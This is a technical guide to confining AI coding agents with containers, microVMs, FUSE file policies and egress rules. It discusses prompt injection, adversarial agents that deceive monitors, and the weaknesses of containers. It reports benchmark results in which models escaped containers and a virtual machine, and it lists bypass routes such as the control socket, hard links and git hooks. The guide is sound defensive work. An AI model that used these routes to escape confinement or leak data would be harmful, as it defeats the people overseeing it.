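# Confining an AI Agent's Side Effects with Containers, FUSE File Policies and Network Rules

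## What an AI agent can do on a computer, and the terms needed to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell or a file editor, in a loop. The most common kind is the coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which writes programs, runs tests and fixes what fails, often for long stretches without a person watching. Coding agents usually run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so they can also delete files, read passwords and send data to strangers. Confining an agent means limiting such effects from outside the model. On Linux, people commonly do this with a container around the agent's processes, a filesystem that applies rules to each file request, and network rules that restrict where the agent's traffic may go.

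### The model, the harness and the shell

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness carries out the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model emits a call to a weather service, and the harness makes the call and adds the forecast to the list of messages that the model takes as input. The model then emits a call to write the file. This loop of calls and results ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

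*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tools that harnesses offer for working with files. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations such as reading, writing and searching. The harness implements these itself, so it can check a path before it opens the file. The shell tool takes a line of text and passes it to the shell, which starts other programs by name. An agent can use it to run any program on the machine, including a compiler, a package manager or a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from the shell tool, but the harness does not control what those programs do once they are running.

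### What a command's text leaves out

The command `cargo build` compiles a project written in the programming language Rust. Most projects depend on other people's code, which may include a script that runs during the build. Zhong and colleagues describe a hypothetical malicious script that reads the user's SSH key (a secret file used to log in to other machines) and changes the user's shell configuration while the compiler works. A harness that asks for approval shows the user only `cargo build`, which looks harmless. The agent may not find out what the script did either, because the build doesn't have to print it.

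A command's effect can be hard to judge even when no script hides it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every command is visible. An agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks data, because the file then contains the inventory. Running each command and observing the result would be too late to prevent a deletion or leak, unless the command ran on a disposable copy with its network traffic held back.

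A side effect is any change or disclosure outside the model's text. An agent can cause one by writing data, reading data or using the network. Some side effects can be undone much more fully than others.

Writing includes creating, changing, renaming and deleting files. Staging makes it reversible by keeping an agent's changes in a separate copy until someone accepts or discards them, so deleting a file in the copy leaves the original in place. This protection ends once someone accepts the changes, and a bad change may look fine at that point. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that holds back doubtful effects until more evidence arrives, describes an agent that follows a web guide and installs a hook. A hook is a script that the version-control program git runs at each commit. Many legitimate projects install hooks, but this hook tries to send out a private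 key, which becomes apparent only when the hook runs.

Reading a file doesn't change the disk, so restoring the disk can't undo the read. Once a secret leaks, the owner can only replace it, so a control on reading must act before the read. Whatever a tool prints goes into the model's input, and a hosted model's input is sent to the provider's servers, so printing a secret can already disclose it. Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the provider as internal to the agent and assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. They can drop this assumption when the model runs inside the isolated environment.

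A request to an outside party also cannot be taken back once it is sent. Hempel and colleagues hold some requests at the boundary and give the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue working. This works if the agent needs only a confirmation. If it needs the real reply, such as the contents of a web page, a person or program has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

### Why the build script could read the key

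The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, memory and network hardware. A process is a running program, with its own memory and an identifying number. A process cannot reach the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls* entry defines as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Processes use system calls to open files, read bytes and connect to network addresses. Countless programs rely on the same, relatively small set of calls. Pirch and colleagues point out that almost every attempt to read stored data passes through the single call `read`, the main exception being files that a process maps into its memory. This makes the kernel's interface a far better place for a checkpoint than the command line.

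Each process also has a user identity, a number that the kernel uses to decide which files the process may open. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers. In the build, the user starts the harness, the harness starts the shell, the shell starts `cargo`, and `cargo` starts the dependency's script, so the script runs with the user's identity. When the script opens the SSH key, the kernel allows it because the key belongs to that user. Ordinary file permissions protect a user's files from other users, but not from programs that run under the user's own identity.

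A mount attaches a filesystem to a directory, so that its contents appear under that path. Different processes can have different mounts, so they may find different files at the same path. Both the container and the FUSE filesystem use mounts.

### A container, a FUSE filesystem, an egress rule

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and users but shares the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known software for building and running containers. Linux provides this separate view through namespaces, which make a global resource appear to the processes inside as their own isolated instance of it (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). A mount namespace isolates the file tree, a network namespace isolates network devices and ports, and a user namespace isolates user IDs. If a container's mounts include the project directory but not the home directory, the build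 script can't read the SSH keys in the home directory, but it can still wreck the project. Because the container shares the host's kernel, a kernel flaw can undo the separation. A microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, instead puts a hypervisor between the agent and the host.

FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace) is the Linux interface that lets an ordinary program, called the FUSE daemon, answer file requests. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* page includes a diagram of how a file is deleted. The command `rm` makes the system call for removing a file. The kernel queues a request, wakes the daemon and puts `rm` to sleep. The daemon reads the request, does the work and writes a reply, and the kernel then wakes `rm` with the result. Before replying, the daemon can apply any rule its author chooses. It can delete the file in the backing directory (the real directory whose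 contents the filesystem presents), delete it only in a staged copy, or return an error. By default FUSE checks no file permissions and leaves the access policy to the daemon, so the kernel does not make up for a check the daemon omits.

Egress is network traffic leaving the agent's environment, and an egress rule states where it may go. The rule is usually an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. It can be enforced by a firewall or by an egress proxy, a program that all of the agent's outgoing requests must pass through. Pirch and colleagues argue that the same limits have to cover browsing, APIs, messaging, e-mail and shell commands, because an agent blocked on one channel can otherwise use another. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in microVMs, notes that a list of hosts controls which hosts an agent may reach but not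 what it sends them. If an approved host fetches addresses on behalf of its callers, the agent can use it to reach hosts that nobody approved.

### Three ways an agent can go wrong

How much confinement is enough depends on what one assumes about the agent.

The mildest assumption is that the agent makes mistakes but nobody is attacking. The model may misread the task, do more than it was asked, or get a command wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent meant to delete a file named `~` but deleted the home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the home directory. To limit the damage from such mistakes, the confinement has to keep irreplaceable files out of reach and make changes inside the project recoverable. It can have some gaps because the agent is not looking for them. The agent may still get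 through one, since a model trying to finish a task will sometimes try a second method when a rule blocks the first.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, which it may follow as if they came from its user. Hempel and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a web page, a file in a repository or an incoming message, but neither the model nor the machine. The misled agent becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, because it stays within its permissions but uses them for someone else. Isolating the agent is not enough, since its job may include both reading the customer list and sending e-mail. The confinement has to consider effects together, above all what the agent has read and where it is now sending data. Hempel and colleagues can do this only by assuming that the agent does not disguise the data it sends.

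Without that assumption, the agent is treated as fully adversarial, meaning that it may attempt any operation and may try to deceive the monitor about its purpose. Sistla and colleagues let the adversary run any command and know the full policy, but not alter the monitor. Pirch and colleagues recommend the same stance on practical grounds, because an operating system must stay secure when its user falls for a phishing message, and they see no prospect of models that reliably resist manipulation. Every route out of the environment must then pass through the control. Against such an agent, Hempel and colleagues still guarantee that no effect leaves the environment or becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside observes a refused effect. They no longer guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. They also exclude escapes from the isolation layer and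 covert channels, which are signals sent by means not intended for communication.

A defence against the adversarial agent does not necessarily protect against the others. For example, even perfect confinement to a project directory does not stop a well-meaning agent from deleting the files inside it.

### The reference monitor

The distinction between accident and malice goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. In it, Anderson (1972) judged that the shared computers of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against a user who set out to break in. Anderson considered users dangerous if they could write and run programs on the machine, as an agent with a shell can.

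Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if the program being checked can alter it. The monitor must also be invoked every time, for every program, including the operating system's own services. Finally, it must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct, which Anderson thought practically impossible for the operating systems of 1972 because they had 100,000 or more instructions.

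For an agent, tamper-proof means that the agent cannot modify the policy or the program enforcing it. Always invoked means that no file path or network route bypasses the check. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor with both properties keeps an agent's actions within a written contract. The proof requires the monitor to intercept the effects and identify them correctly, but it does not depend on how the model behaves. Real systems meet the requirement of smallness least well. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy language in Lean, which lets a computer check proofs about the policies, but their list of parts that must be trusted still includes the host's entire kernel, system-call tracing, the filesystem overlay and the network proxy.

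### Instructions and command filters

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do, either in the prompt or in a project file that the harness loads at the start. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. They meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model may ignore an instruction, or lose it when the harness condenses a long session to save space. Injected text enters the same input as the user's instructions and can override them. Nobody can establish by analysis that a large model will obey an instruction.

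Command filters offer stronger protection because ordinary code enforces them. A filter compares the command string with patterns, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in 4,700 lines of code for Codex and 122 rules in 5,600 lines for Visual Studio Code's Copilot. Such rules still provide limited protection, because a program can delete a file in many ways without mentioning `rm`, and a command that every filter approves, such as a build, can do nearly anything. Claude Code's filter splits compound commands into their parts and strips common wrappers before comparing them, but Anthropic still warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code's rules for file paths do not apply to a script that opens files itself.

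A filter acts once, before the command starts, but the effects come later, from processes that the filter never examines. It is therefore not "always invoked" in Anderson's sense. It may also be within the agent's reach. In all four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the checks on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed untrusted input. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe filters as guardrails against accidents that will not stop a subprocess written to get around them. That description is about right, and filters are still useful for an agent that merely makes mistakes.

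A control on effects instead restricts what any process can do, whichever program it runs. A one-line rule that no process in this environment may open the SSH key covers `cargo`, Python and programs that do not exist yet. The rule cannot take purpose into account, because the system call looks the same whether the key is read for the task or to steal it. Path and destination alone would not have distinguished the two identical uploads. Sistla and colleagues distinguish them by attaching a sensitivity label to each file and carrying the label along when data moves, so after the copy the report counts as confidential and the second upload fails.

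## What a Docker container separates and what it shares with the host

A container with access to only the project directory hides the SSH key from the malicious build script, but the script can still send the source code to a stranger or leave code in the project that later runs on the host. The container combines several kernel features, each of which limits a different side effect.

### What happens at launch

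The command `docker run` passes a request to the Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root. The daemon prepares an image, which is a file tree holding the programs and libraries of a Linux system but no kernel. It then starts a process to which this tree appears as the whole disk. According to Docker's security documentation, each new container also gets its own set of namespaces and control groups. On the host, the container is an ordinary process with restrictions. Any process it starts inherits them, so they apply to the shell, the compiler and the dependency's script.

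The restrictions cover only what runs inside the container. Some setups keep the harness on the host and send only shell commands into the container. In these setups, the harness's built-in file tools still act on the host with the user's permissions.

### Files, processes, network and users

The mount namespace is the main protection against accidental deletion and stolen secrets, because processes in the container can access only the image's files and whatever host directories the user has added. New and changed files go into a writable layer specific to that container. If an agent breaks the system libraries while installing a package, the damage is limited to that layer, and the user can delete the container and start another.

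The process namespace hides the host's other programs from the agent. If the agent tries to stop a stuck test server by killing every Python process, it kills only those in its own container. It also cannot inspect the memory of other programs on the host, such as a password manager.

The network namespace prevents the agent from reaching services that listen only on the host's local address, such as a development database without a password. It does little to prevent data leaks, because a default container can still connect to the internet, so limiting leaks also requires an egress rule. Containers on the same host can also reach one another unless the user restricts this, and Docker compares them to physical machines connected to a common Ethernet switch.

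A user namespace maps the container's user IDs to different IDs on the host. Without one, root in the container has user ID 0, the same as root on the host. This matters if a process gets out of the container or writes to a shared host directory. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* gives an example in which user 0 inside the container becomes user 231072 outside, an ID that matches no real account and has no privileges on the host. The remapping therefore limits the damage a process can do if another layer fails.

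Docker leaves this remapping off by default. When it is on, a remapped user cannot write to a shared project directory until someone adjusts the file ownership. Remapping also does not work with containers that share the host's network or process namespace, and a privileged container has to opt out of it. A simpler step is to run the agent as an ordinary user inside the container, which Docker calls the best way to prevent privilege-escalation attacks from within the container. The Docker daemon still runs as root in both cases, but Docker's separate rootless mode runs the daemon without root as well.

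### Resources, privileges and system calls

Control groups measure and limit the memory, processor time and disk traffic that a group of processes uses, but they do not protect data. By default, a container can use the host's resources without limit, according to the training company KodeKloud. Control groups therefore stop a runaway test loop from freezing the whole machine only if the user sets a limit. The options `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` cap the memory, the processor time and the number of processes.

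Linux divides the power of root into separate privileges called capabilities. Docker drops every capability that is not on its default allowlist, so root in a default container is much weaker than root on the host. It cannot load code into the kernel, set the system clock, reboot the machine or mount filesystems, including FUSE filesystems. The default list is a compromise meant to suit many kinds of software. Docker recommends removing every capability that the container's processes do not explicitly need, and most coding tasks need few or none.

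Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, is a kernel feature that filters system calls. When a process makes a call that the filter does not permit, the kernel returns a permission error instead of carrying it out. Docker's default profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". Many of the blocked calls would also fail for lack of a capability, so the filter serves as a backup if the capability check is missing. Others affect resources that namespaces do not separate, such as the system clock and the kernel's key store. Docker blocks a few because their code has a poor security record. One example is io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, whose flaws have let processes break out of containers.

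A seccomp filter can examine a system call's number and numeric arguments. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. The filter can therefore block mounting, but it cannot block the opening of one particular file. Blocking all file opens is impractical because almost no program would start. Seccomp protects the kernel from the agent but does very little to protect the files the agent is supposed to work on.

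Linux can also enforce rules deeper in the kernel, when it opens a file or creates a network connection. AppArmor and SELinux are the two common systems for this. Docker supplies an AppArmor profile for containers, and Red Hat supplies SELinux policies. The host's configuration determines whether they apply.

### Bind mounts

An agent confined to an image would be safe but could do little useful work, because the project is on the host. The usual solution is a bind mount, which makes a host directory visible at a path inside the container. The agent then works on the original files, so deleting a file there deletes it from the host, and restarting the container does not restore it.

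Docker lets a user share any host directory with a container, including the root of the disk, and the container then has full access to it. For this reason Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon. A careful user mounts only the project and makes everything the agent doesn't need to change read-only. The agent can still read files in a read-only mount, including any file of passwords in the project. The user can hide such a file by mounting an empty one over it, but has to know its path before the container starts.

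A writable project also gives the agent a delayed way to affect the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists files that run during normal development, including git hooks, build files, editor tasks and the agent's own configuration. If the agent changes one of these inside the container, the change takes effect with the user's full permissions when the user commits, builds or opens the project on the host. Git hooks need a separate check because `git diff` does not show them. Docker advises treating files from an agent like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and reviewing them before running anything.

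### Settings that undo the separation

Docker lets users turn off each of the separations above, usually because some legitimate program needs it off. People tend to turn one off when a tool fails inside the container and a search result recommends a flag that does this. The table lists the mistakes that matter most for agents.

| Mistake | Separation lost | Setting that restores it |
|---|---|---|
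| Privileged mode (`--privileged`) | Nearly every limit on the container's root user, including those on devices and system calls | Leave the flag out; grant only the capability or device that the task needs |
| The host's Docker control socket inside the container | All separation from the host, because the agent can direct a daemon that runs as root | Remove the socket; if the agent has to build images, give it a separate Docker Engine inside a virtual machine |
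| Writable mounts of host directories | Protection of the host's files against changes and deletion | Mount only the project, add `:ro` to the rest, or let the agent work on a copy |
| Excess capabilities, above all `SYS_ADMIN` | The limits that keep the container's root user weaker than the host's | `--cap-drop=ALL`, then `--cap-add` for each capability the task needs |
| Host networking (`--network=host`) | The container's own network, along with any rule tied to it | A Docker network made for the agent, or `--network=none` |
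| Secrets in environment variables | Secrecy of the credentials from every program that the agent starts | Leave the variables unset; let a proxy outside the container add credentials to approved requests |

The control socket is the worst of these because it looks harmless. It is a single file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon, and people mount it so that an agent can build images or start a test database. The agent can then have the daemon start a new container with different settings, so no other setting on the original container makes up for mounting the socket. `SYS_ADMIN` is also easy to underestimate because it counts as one capability, but Red Hat notes that it bundles many privileges, some of which normally only root has.

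Agents often get their API keys through environment variables. Child processes inherit these variables, so a key meant for the harness also reaches a dependency's build script. The Cyber Scheme's *Virtualisation and Containerisation*, a syllabus for security testers, lists this among the common weaknesses of containers, along with missing patches, weak file permissions and missing resource limits.

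Docker Desktop, Docker's product for personal computers, has a hardened mode for people who cannot avoid privileged containers. This mode puts every container in a user namespace, so a privileged container can no longer break into Docker Desktop's virtual machine or into other containers.

### One kernel for the host and every container

Even a perfectly configured container sends its system calls to the host's kernel. The namespaces, capability checks and seccomp filter are all part of that kernel, so a single flaw in it can defeat all of them.

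In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw nicknamed Copy Fail. Linux keeps recently read files in memory and uses the same cached copy for all processes, whichever container they are in. Docker (2026) explains that the flaw let an unprivileged process alter the cached copies of files that it had permission only to read. A change made in one container could then appear on the host and in other containers that used the same file. Docker's default settings allowed everything the process needed. Kernels going back to 2017 were vulnerable, and the cloud security company Wiz reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

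Docker responded by blocking access to the affected part of the kernel in its default profiles. Its first attempt broke networking for many 32-bit programs, and the version that worked, Docker Engine 29.4.3, relies partly on AppArmor or SELinux being active on the host. Docker calls the kernel patch "the real fix". But several distributions had no patch ready when the flaw became public, so for some days changing the container's settings was the quickest protection.

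A virtual machine puts a second kernel, the guest kernel, between the agent and the host. It handles the agent's system calls, and a flaw in it gives the agent control of the guest only. To reach the host, the agent needs another flaw in the hypervisor, the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or the software that emulates a disk and a network card for the guest. Together, these normally involve much less code than the full system-call interface. MITRE, an American research organisation, gives this as the reason containers generally count as the weaker form of isolation. Microsoft says it does not consider the kernel a sufficient security boundary where hostile workloads from different customers share a machine.

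### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor, which Google developed, keeps the container's form but changes what answers its system calls. An ordinary program intercepts them and does much of the work that the kernel would do, and for the rest it makes a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. A flaw in some rarely used kernel function is then often out of the agent's reach, because gVisor never calls that function. The cost is extra work on each intercepted call, and some software fails because gVisor does not reproduce all of Linux. The container security vendor Aqua Security adds that gVisor containers still need control groups, since they compete with everything else on the host for memory and processor time.

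A microVM goes further and boots an unmodified Linux kernel for each workload. This avoids most of gVisor's problems with missing system calls, but each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and hardware support for virtualisation. MicroVMs start faster than traditional virtual machines because they omit most of the emulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker is a well-known example. According to the hosting company Northflank, Kata Containers runs container workloads inside microVMs, so users can keep using container images.

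*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that providers running models at very large scale typically use stronger isolation, either microVMs or gVisor, while much of the open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on plain Docker.

### When a plain container is enough

Plain Docker has practical advantages over a virtual machine. A container starts almost as fast as any other process and reserves no memory for a second kernel. It runs on rented cloud machines that are themselves virtual machines and may not allow another one inside. GPU access is also simpler, because programs in the container use the host's driver, whereas a virtual machine needs a GPU, or a share of one, assigned to it through extra hardware and driver support. For an agent that trains models, simpler GPU access can be enough reason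 to choose Docker.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that sandboxes rarely fail because the boundary is weak in theory, and that many are easy to escape because people build them badly. Docker's documentation gives this some support. It lists more than a dozen kernel flaws from 2013 to 2016 that Docker's default settings made harmless, provided that nobody had added capabilities or used privileged mode. Exploiting many of these flaws required system calls that a default container cannot make.

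Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models given a shell can escape from containers with a deliberately added, known weakness. The researchers found that models from late 2025 escaped mainly when the container was misconfigured, but by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. Good configuration removes only some of these weaknesses. The others are flaws in the kernel or the container software that need patches, and one such flaw, Copy Fail, was exploitable under default settings before many users could get a patch.

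The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the stricter view. According to Marchand and colleagues, its guidance treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the workload does not need. However, in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that an OpenAI model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, though not from Firecracker, and concludes that rapid patching is now a requirement.

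Coder's chief executive uses a public rating scale that gives one point to a rule the agent's process can ignore and two to a rule the process cannot bypass but an operator can change. Namespaces and seccomp get three points because the kernel enforces them irreversibly. A microVM gets four because the protected resource does not exist inside it. TechRadar's column therefore presents the plain container as a weaker boundary than a microVM, even though it plays down escapes.

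A plain container with careful mounts and default or stricter settings is a sensible choice against mistakes, since an agent that misreads an instruction does not exploit a kernel vulnerability by accident. It is not enough for an agent that may be adversarial, or for one that reads untrusted content and is good at hacking, because such an agent could escape through a vulnerability in the kernel that the container shares with the host.

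### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's own product for coding agents (command `sbx`), isolates each agent in a microVM rather than a plain container. The agent can become root and install what it likes there, because the hypervisor confines it, not the permissions inside the microVM. Each microVM also has its own Docker Engine, so the agent can build images and start containers without the host's control socket. This removes the usual reason for giving an agent access to that socket, the worst mistake in the table.

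The user chooses how the project gets in when creating the sandbox, and Docker describes three arrangements:

- In a mountless sandbox, the agent receives no host directory and works on the microVM's own disk, which lasts until the user deletes the sandbox.
- With a direct mount, the agent edits the host's files in place. Docker states plainly that no boundary exists between these edits and the host's filesystem, so the microVM does nothing to protect the project.
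- In clone mode, the microVM gets the repository read-only and the agent works on a private copy. Its changes reach the host only when the user fetches them through git.

Clone mode is a form of staging, and it protects git hooks and editor settings on the host along with the source code. The agent can still read everything in the read-only mount, including files that git ignores, such as a `.env` file of passwords. Users have to request clone mode, which is safer than the default, because running `sbx run` without a path gives the agent a direct mount of the current directory. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for its developers, says that users can add more directories and make each one read-only, but warns that every addition widens what the agent can reach.

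Administrators can set rules about which host paths a sandbox may mount, for reading or for writing. Collabnix's *Filesystem Enforcement Demo*, a workshop exercise, states that these rules are checked when the sandbox is created, not when a program inside it opens a file. In the exercise, a request to create a sandbox with the user's SSH directory as an extra mount fails with an error, and the sandbox never starts. The same happens with a project directory that no rule allows. Docker's documentation is consistent with this. It says that mounts are chosen when the sandbox is created and describes file policies as checks on the workspace path.

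Collabnix argues that checking directories when the sandbox is created is stronger than filtering at run time, because a forbidden directory never exists inside the sandbox and the agent never has a chance to read it. This is true for whole directories, but the check cannot apply different rules to files within an allowed directory, so it cannot make the source code writable while keeping the `.env` file beside it secret. The check also relies on file paths. Docker warns that if a file in the workspace is a hard link (a second name for a file stored elsewhere), the agent can read and change that file despite a rule against its other path. Clone mode prevents the changes but not the reading.

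Some things cross the boundary by design. The sandbox's outgoing TCP connections pass through a proxy on the host, which applies a network policy and adds API keys to approved requests, so the keys stay outside the microVM. SSH keys also stay outside, but by default programs in the sandbox can have the host sign with them. A misled agent could therefore log in to another machine with a key it never reads. Tool servers that the user registers on the host run there with the host's permissions, and Docker says to treat them as trusted. Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox can write to this store, it can change the skills that an agent in another sandbox later uses, even though the two sandboxes have no network connection.

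## File rules enforced by a FUSE filesystem

A FUSE filesystem can let an agent edit a mounted project's source code while keeping the project's `.env` file of passwords secret, because the FUSE daemon can apply a separate rule to each file and operation.

### One open request, step by step

Suppose `/workspace` in the agent's container is a FUSE mount and the malicious build script opens `/workspace/.env`. The script makes a system call to open the file, and the kernel works through the path from left to right. At `/workspace` it enters the FUSE filesystem, so it queues a lookup request for `.env` and suspends the script.

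The daemon reads the request from `/dev/fuse`, the device through which the kernel and FUSE daemons exchange messages. It finds the file in the backing directory and replies with the file's size, owner and permission bits, and a number that identifies the file in later requests. The kernel then sends an open request with this number, the kind of access the script requested, and the script's user, group and process IDs.

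The daemon then turns the number back into a path and looks for a matching policy rule. To refuse access, it replies with an error code, and the script gets "permission denied" before reading any data. To allow access, it opens the real file in the backing directory under its own identity and replies with a handle. The kernel then gives the script an ordinary file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. When the script reads the file, the kernel sends the handle to the daemon, which copies data from the backing file into its reply.

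Creating, renaming, linking and deleting have their own request types, which are the same whichever program makes the change.

### A policy in a few lines

The function below takes a path inside the project, an operation and a caller, and returns one of four answers. The first matching line determines the answer.

```
READING  = {lookup, list, read}
CHANGING = {create, write, truncate, rename, delete}

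decide(path, operation, caller):
    if caller.user != AGENT:                                    return deny
    if path matches ".env" or "secrets/**":                     return deny
    if path matches ".git/hooks/**" and operation in CHANGING:  return ask
    if operation in READING:                                    return allow
    if operation in CHANGING:                                   return stage
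    return deny
```

For `stage`, the daemon shows the agent the staged result as if it were real. For `ask`, it withholds its reply until a person decides, and the program sleeps in the meantime. The daemon should deny the access after a time limit, because an unanswered question would otherwise block the agent forever. The last line denies any operation the author forgot, such as creating a hard link.

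`truncate` is on the list because a program can destroy a file's contents without writing to it. Cutting the file to zero length can reach the daemon as a metadata change to its size, so a policy that checks only write requests would not block it.

The caller is the weakest of the three inputs. A user ID can separate the agent from everyone else, but a rule that trusts a program by its name gives little protection, because the agent can rename a program or write its own. The process ID is also missing or wrong in some requests, such as when the kernel later writes cached data back to the daemon, so the daemon should check the caller when the file is opened.

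Listing secrets by name works only if the list is complete. The documentation for jai, a sandbox from Stanford, warns of its masking option that "You cannot enumerate and mask every sensitive file." An allowlist of readable directories is safer where the task permits one. A policy can either refuse access to a file or hide it. agentignore, a FUSE filesystem for agents, hides files that match its rules, even from a program that opens them directly. Hiding a file gives the agent no obstacle to work around, but the agent may then create a new `.env`. The policy must also block the creation of files with hidden names, or accepting the staged changes could overwrite the real file.

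A bind mount applies only one read or write setting to everything beneath it, and that setting is fixed at launch. Zhong and colleagues point out that changing the exposed paths means recreating the container, and that a fixed view cannot pause an unforeseen access until the user decides whether to allow it. A FUSE daemon can check its current rules on every request, so the user can allow or block access to a path while the agent works.

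### Who may send requests

The daemon opens backing files under its own identity, so the kernel checks the daemon's permissions, not the script's. A daemon that runs as root can open any file. If it forwards every request without checking the caller, it becomes a confused deputy, letting any process that can reach the mount read files meant only for root.

The mount option `default_permissions` makes the kernel compare the caller's user and group with the file's owner and permission bits. According to Debian's *fuse(8)*, the kernel's check and the daemon's own check must then both succeed, and a filesystem that does no permission checks of its own should generally turn the option on. The kernel's check is only a minimum for an agent, because the agent often runs as the user who owns the project, and the permission bits then allow it everything.

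FUSE defines a request that tests whether a caller may access a file, but according to the documentation for the programming language Racket, the kernel does not send it when `default_permissions` is on. A policy placed only in the code for that request would never run with the option on. The policy belongs in the code that handles opening, creating, renaming and similar operations.

By default, only the user who mounted a FUSE filesystem can use it, and even root cannot. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this is because the FUSE daemon could otherwise record the exact order and timing of other users' file operations or stall their programs indefinitely. The option `allow_other` lifts the restriction. Agent setups often need it because the Docker daemon runs as root, and because the FUSE daemon should run as a different user from the agent so that the agent cannot stop it. On most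 systems, an administrator has to permit the option in `/etc/fuse.conf` before an ordinary user can set it.

The `allow_other` option lets other users on the host send requests too, so the caller check becomes essential. The kernel still limits access to processes in the mount's user namespace or its descendants. A container's own user namespace is a descendant of the host's, so the container can use a mount made on the host.

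A bug in the daemon is less harmful if the daemon has few privileges. Debian describes a `drop_privileges` option for this. With it, a privileged helper sets up the mount, then starts the daemon with no capabilities and no way to regain them. The daemon can still use the device that the helper opened for it.

### Links and renames

Rules name paths, but a path is only one way to refer to a file. Most mistakes in file policies come from this difference.

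A symbolic link is a small file that contains another file's path. When a program opens one, the kernel gets that path from the FUSE daemon and follows it through the agent's own file tree. If the path leads outside the FUSE mount, the daemon never receives a request for the target. Only the container's other mounts then limit what the agent can reach, which is a reason to use both FUSE rules and a container.

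Links are more dangerous on the daemon's side. If the daemon opens a backing file by its path, it may follow a link through the host's file tree with its own privileges and give the agent a file from outside the project. Checking the path first does not fully prevent this, because the directory can change between the check and the open, which security researchers call a race between check and use. The kernel can instead keep the lookup inside the project during the open, and the daemon can then apply its rules to the file it opened. The Go library in Ecosyste.ms' *securefs* has the kernel enforce this limit through the Linux call `openat2`, with a flag that keeps the whole lookup inside a chosen directory. crosvm, a virtual machine monitor, defines the same flag in its file server for guests.

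Hard links cause the same problem for a FUSE policy as for Docker's path rules, because a rule on one name of a file does not cover its other names. Ubuntu's *File handling* explains that users cannot create hard links to files they can't already read and write. If the agent runs as the user, this protects root's files but not the user's own. A daemon can refuse requests to create hard links, and it can refuse access to files that already have more than one name or ask before allowing it. It can also attach a rule to the file's identity on disk, which all its names share.

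Renaming a file or its parent directory can remove the file's protection. If the policy protects everything in `secrets/`, renaming that directory leaves its contents unprotected. This happens even when the daemon only stages the move, because the agent can then read the files in the staged view. The daemon has to check both the old and new paths and refuse to move a directory that contains anything protected. If the new name already exists, the daemon should also treat the move as a deletion of the existing file, since the rename replaces it.

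### Open files, caches and passthrough

Changing a rule does not close files that are already open. The FUSE daemon can apply the new rule to later reads and writes on those files, but only when the kernel passes them to the daemon instead of using its cache. To withdraw access fully, the daemon must also tell the kernel to discard its cached copy of the file, or the user must stop the process. Anything the agent has already read stays in its memory.

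The kernel caches the daemon's replies to avoid repeated requests. With libfuse, the usual library for writing FUSE daemons, names and file attributes stay valid for one second by default. A rule that hides a file at lookup can therefore take a second to apply, unless the daemon sets this time to zero. The kernel also caches file contents, so a read may never produce a request. A rule checked at open still works, because the kernel normally sends a new open request even when it has the file's contents cached.

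The `kernel_cache` option keeps a file's contents in the cache from one open to the next. Debian recommends it only where files change solely through the FUSE filesystem. It is unsuitable for a project that the user edits on the host while the agent works on it, because the agent could keep reading an old version. The alternative, `auto_cache`, discards the cached contents at open if the file's size or modification time has changed.

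Passthrough removes the daemon from reads and writes. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE Passthrough* describes how the daemon registers an open backing file with the kernel and identifies that file in its reply to an open request. The kernel then performs reads, writes and memory mapping directly on the backing file. The daemon still receives lookups, deletions, renames and every new open request.

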